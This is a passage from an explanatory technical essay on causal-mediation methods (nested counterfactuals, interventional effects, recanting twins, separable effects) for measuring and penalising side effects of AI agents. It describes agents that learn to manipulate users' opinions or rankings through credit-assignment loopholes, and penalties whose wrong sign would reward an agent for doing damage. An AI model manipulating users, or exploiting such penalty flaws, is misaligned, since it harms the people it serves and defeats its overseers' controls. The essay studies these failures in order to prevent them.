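Now suppose the flashy weapon is a mace. Watching the opponent teaches the player how to use a mace, so his skill and his ranking change together. The score requires a player who has learned to use a mace but still ranks the two weapons equally, and the data contain no such player. A model could attribute the purchase either to the ranking or to the skill. With invented prices of 2 for the longsword and 10 for the mace, the scores are:

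| Opponent's weapon | Actual spending | Score if the model credits the ranking | Score if the model credits the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mace | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Both models fit the data perfectly. If the agent learns the one that credits skill, it will choose the opponent with the mace, as it would have without the correction. A model that splits the credit equally would score the mace at 6, and the agent would still choose it.

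Statisticians would call this a failure of positivity, the requirement that the relevant values of the mediator have some chance of occurring under each action. Miles notes that research on mediation has paid little attention to this requirement. Assuming cross-world independence does not help, because the formula uses the outcome for a combination of action and mediator that never occurs.

A larger dataset might contain a few players with the missing combination, but they could be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' strength and buys the mace for its looks. The agent might then choose every player's opponents based on that one artist.

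Tom Everitt, a co-author of the work on incentives, agreed that the agent could still influence the ranking as a side effect, and said he and his co-authors had adopted the name "instrumental control incentive" to clarify this distinction. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than an ordinary side effect, since the agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player. Everitt is correct about the definition, because changing the player's ranking adds nothing to the score under the model that credits skill, but the outcome for the player is the same as before.

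The researcher Koen Holtman suggested holding skill at its original value, as with the ranking. In this example, the mace would then lose its advantage. But the designers would have to realize that skill was standing in for the ranking, and the agent would no longer be rewarded for teaching people to play. Holtman acknowledged that extending this to more variables would steadily weaken the agent's ability to increase purchases, and that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result.

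Holtman also doubted that a recommender could learn a user's original opinions from clicks. Carey and colleagues had suggested training the prediction model on users who had each seen only one post. Holtman thought this would work in principle but leave far less data, and might make the recommendations much worse.

### Random draws in place of a person's own value

If a nested counterfactual isn't identifiable, researchers can instead estimate a randomized interventional effect, which replaces the mediator value a person would have had with a random draw from the values of similar people. Miles gives the example of two drug regimens for HIV, where the mediator is how reliably patients take their pills. Each patient on one regimen gets a level of reliability drawn at random from the levels that patients with the same background would show on the other regimen. Researchers can identify this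 effect without cross-world independence, and even when there is a recanting witness, if they have measured the common causes.

The direct and indirect versions of this effect add up to the effect of an intervention that also assigns the mediator at random, which may differ from the ordinary total effect.

Farquhar and colleagues do something similar when they sample the delicate state under a trusted default policy. Unless the simulator reuses the same random draws, the sampled opinions are those of a similar user, not necessarily the ones this user would have had under the default policy.

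Miles objects that an interventional indirect effect can be non-zero even if the action affects nobody through the mediator. A simple version of the objection divides users into two equal groups:

- Political posts give the first group a new opinion, but these users never click, whatever their opinions.
- The second group would click if they held the new opinion, but the posts never change their minds.

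No user clicks differently because of a changed opinion. But after the posts, half of all users hold the new opinion, so a random draw gives it to half of the second group. Those users, a quarter of the total, click. Without the posts, nobody holds the opinion and nobody clicks, so the interventional effect is 25 percentage points. In Miles's own counterexample, the effect can come arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction.

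If designers knew each user's group beforehand, they could draw opinions within each group, and the effect would be zero. In Miles's counterexample, the groups differ in a variable that the action can influence, and Miles shows that drawing within levels of that variable does not solve the problem.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen argued that such a complete separation between the groups would be extremely unusual. Miles shows that ruling it out ensures the measure is zero when nobody has an indirect effect. Even then, the measure can have the wrong sign when the true indirect effects all have the same sign. The rarity of such cases is also less reassuring for an agent than for a medical study, because the agent selects its own actions and may find the unusual ones.

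*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (Gong and Zhu, 2021) proposes another substitute, which recomputes the variables on the chosen path using an independent draw of the background randomness. The resulting effect is identifiable even with a recanting witness, but it no longer compares two actions under the same random draw, which was the original reason for using a structural causal model.

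### Recanting twins

In 2023, Iván Díaz introduced a more targeted substitute that uses a random draw from the witness's distribution, called its recanting twin. Researchers use the witness's own value on the path they want to measure and the twin's value on the other branch. For example, to measure the post's effect through the friends, they let the friends respond to the user's own interest and make the click depend on the twin's interest.

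The total effect then divides into one part for each path and an extra term that can be non-zero only when there is a recanting witness. Each path's part is zero whenever that path has no effect on any individual, so recanting twins pass the test that Miles's interventional effects fail. But they can also miss an effect. In the example with the political post, the twin effect through the friends is 0 under both explanations, even though the nested counterfactual gives −50 points under one of them.

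*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the two definitions disagree, and proves that they coincide in a linear outcome model if the witness and the later mediator do not interact. The seepage example with Y = 2W + 3L meets this condition. If the damage function also contained the term 4WL, the definitions could give different answers, but they would still agree if the rest of the model were linear and the pump changed the field's water by the same amount for all comparable fields.

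Le and colleagues then simulated four non-linear scenarios with 320 settings in all. The two kinds of effect had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. The rate depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values under the two actions, which nobody can observe. For yes-or-no outcomes, the paper also gives an upper limit, calculable from data, on the gap between the definitions. Designers should calculate that limit before using recanting twins in a penalty, because an effect with the wrong sign would reward the agent for doing damage.

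### Missing witnesses and missing mediators

All of this assumes that researchers have measured the witness. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, show how to estimate the effect without that measurement when the path of interest bypasses the witness. In the irrigation example, researchers could estimate the damage from vibration without knowing how wet the field is. The method uses two proxies for the hidden variable, here perhaps a satellite image and the state of the weeds. The proxies must carry enough information about the field's water and satisfy the method's restrictions on how they relate to the other variables. If the variables take a limited number of values, each proxy needs at least as many values as the witness. The method still requires cross-world independence, and it doesn't separate the two paths that run through the field.

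In *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*, Lai, Yu and Huang (2025) trace failures of cross-world independence to mediators left out of the model. They recommend that researchers include enough mediators, just as they try to measure enough common causes. Designers can act on this advice, but each added mediator also adds paths. Separating every path through a witness then requires the stronger assumption that the witness's value under one action is independent of its value under the other. This is hard to believe about opinions, since people who would be interested in politics without seeing a post are probably more likely to be interested after seeing one.

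### Dividing the action

Separable effects replace the nested counterfactual with an action that someone could actually take. The researcher splits the original action into components that work through different paths, then carries out only some of them. Lai and colleagues extend this approach to models with several mediators and work out the assumptions it needs.

The irrigation pump is a good candidate because a quiet pump would water the field without shaking the bank, and a vibrating plate would shake the bank without watering the field. Running either machine alone is an ordinary experiment in a single world. The results apply to the original pump only if the quiet pump waters the field as the original does, the plate shakes the bank as the original does, and neither machine affects the damage by another route.

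Dividing the action does not separate paths that share their first step. Seepage and run-off both begin with water in the field, so no combination of pumps and plates could make the field wet for the bank and dry for everything else. Designers would have to intervene further along the path, for example by putting a waterproof barrier between the field and the bank. The barrier works here because the field is always dry when the pump is off, so the bank gets the same input as it would under the default action. If some fields were wet even with the pump off, designers would also need to know which ones.

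Software agents often act through separate commands, which makes their actions easier to divide. The office agent used separate commands to move salary records into a shared folder and to open that folder to outside guests. Designers could replay the task in a copy of the system, leaving out the command that opened the folder, and compare who could read the records with and without it. They would not need to assume anything about independence across worlds if the copy behaved like the original and they kept the agent's other commands the same.

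A persuasive message is harder to divide, because the same words may both inform a reader and change their opinions. For such actions, designers could use a simulator if they trust its rules, or an interventional effect if an average over similar users is enough. They could use recanting twins if they need to separate paths through a recanting witness and can show that the possible error is small.
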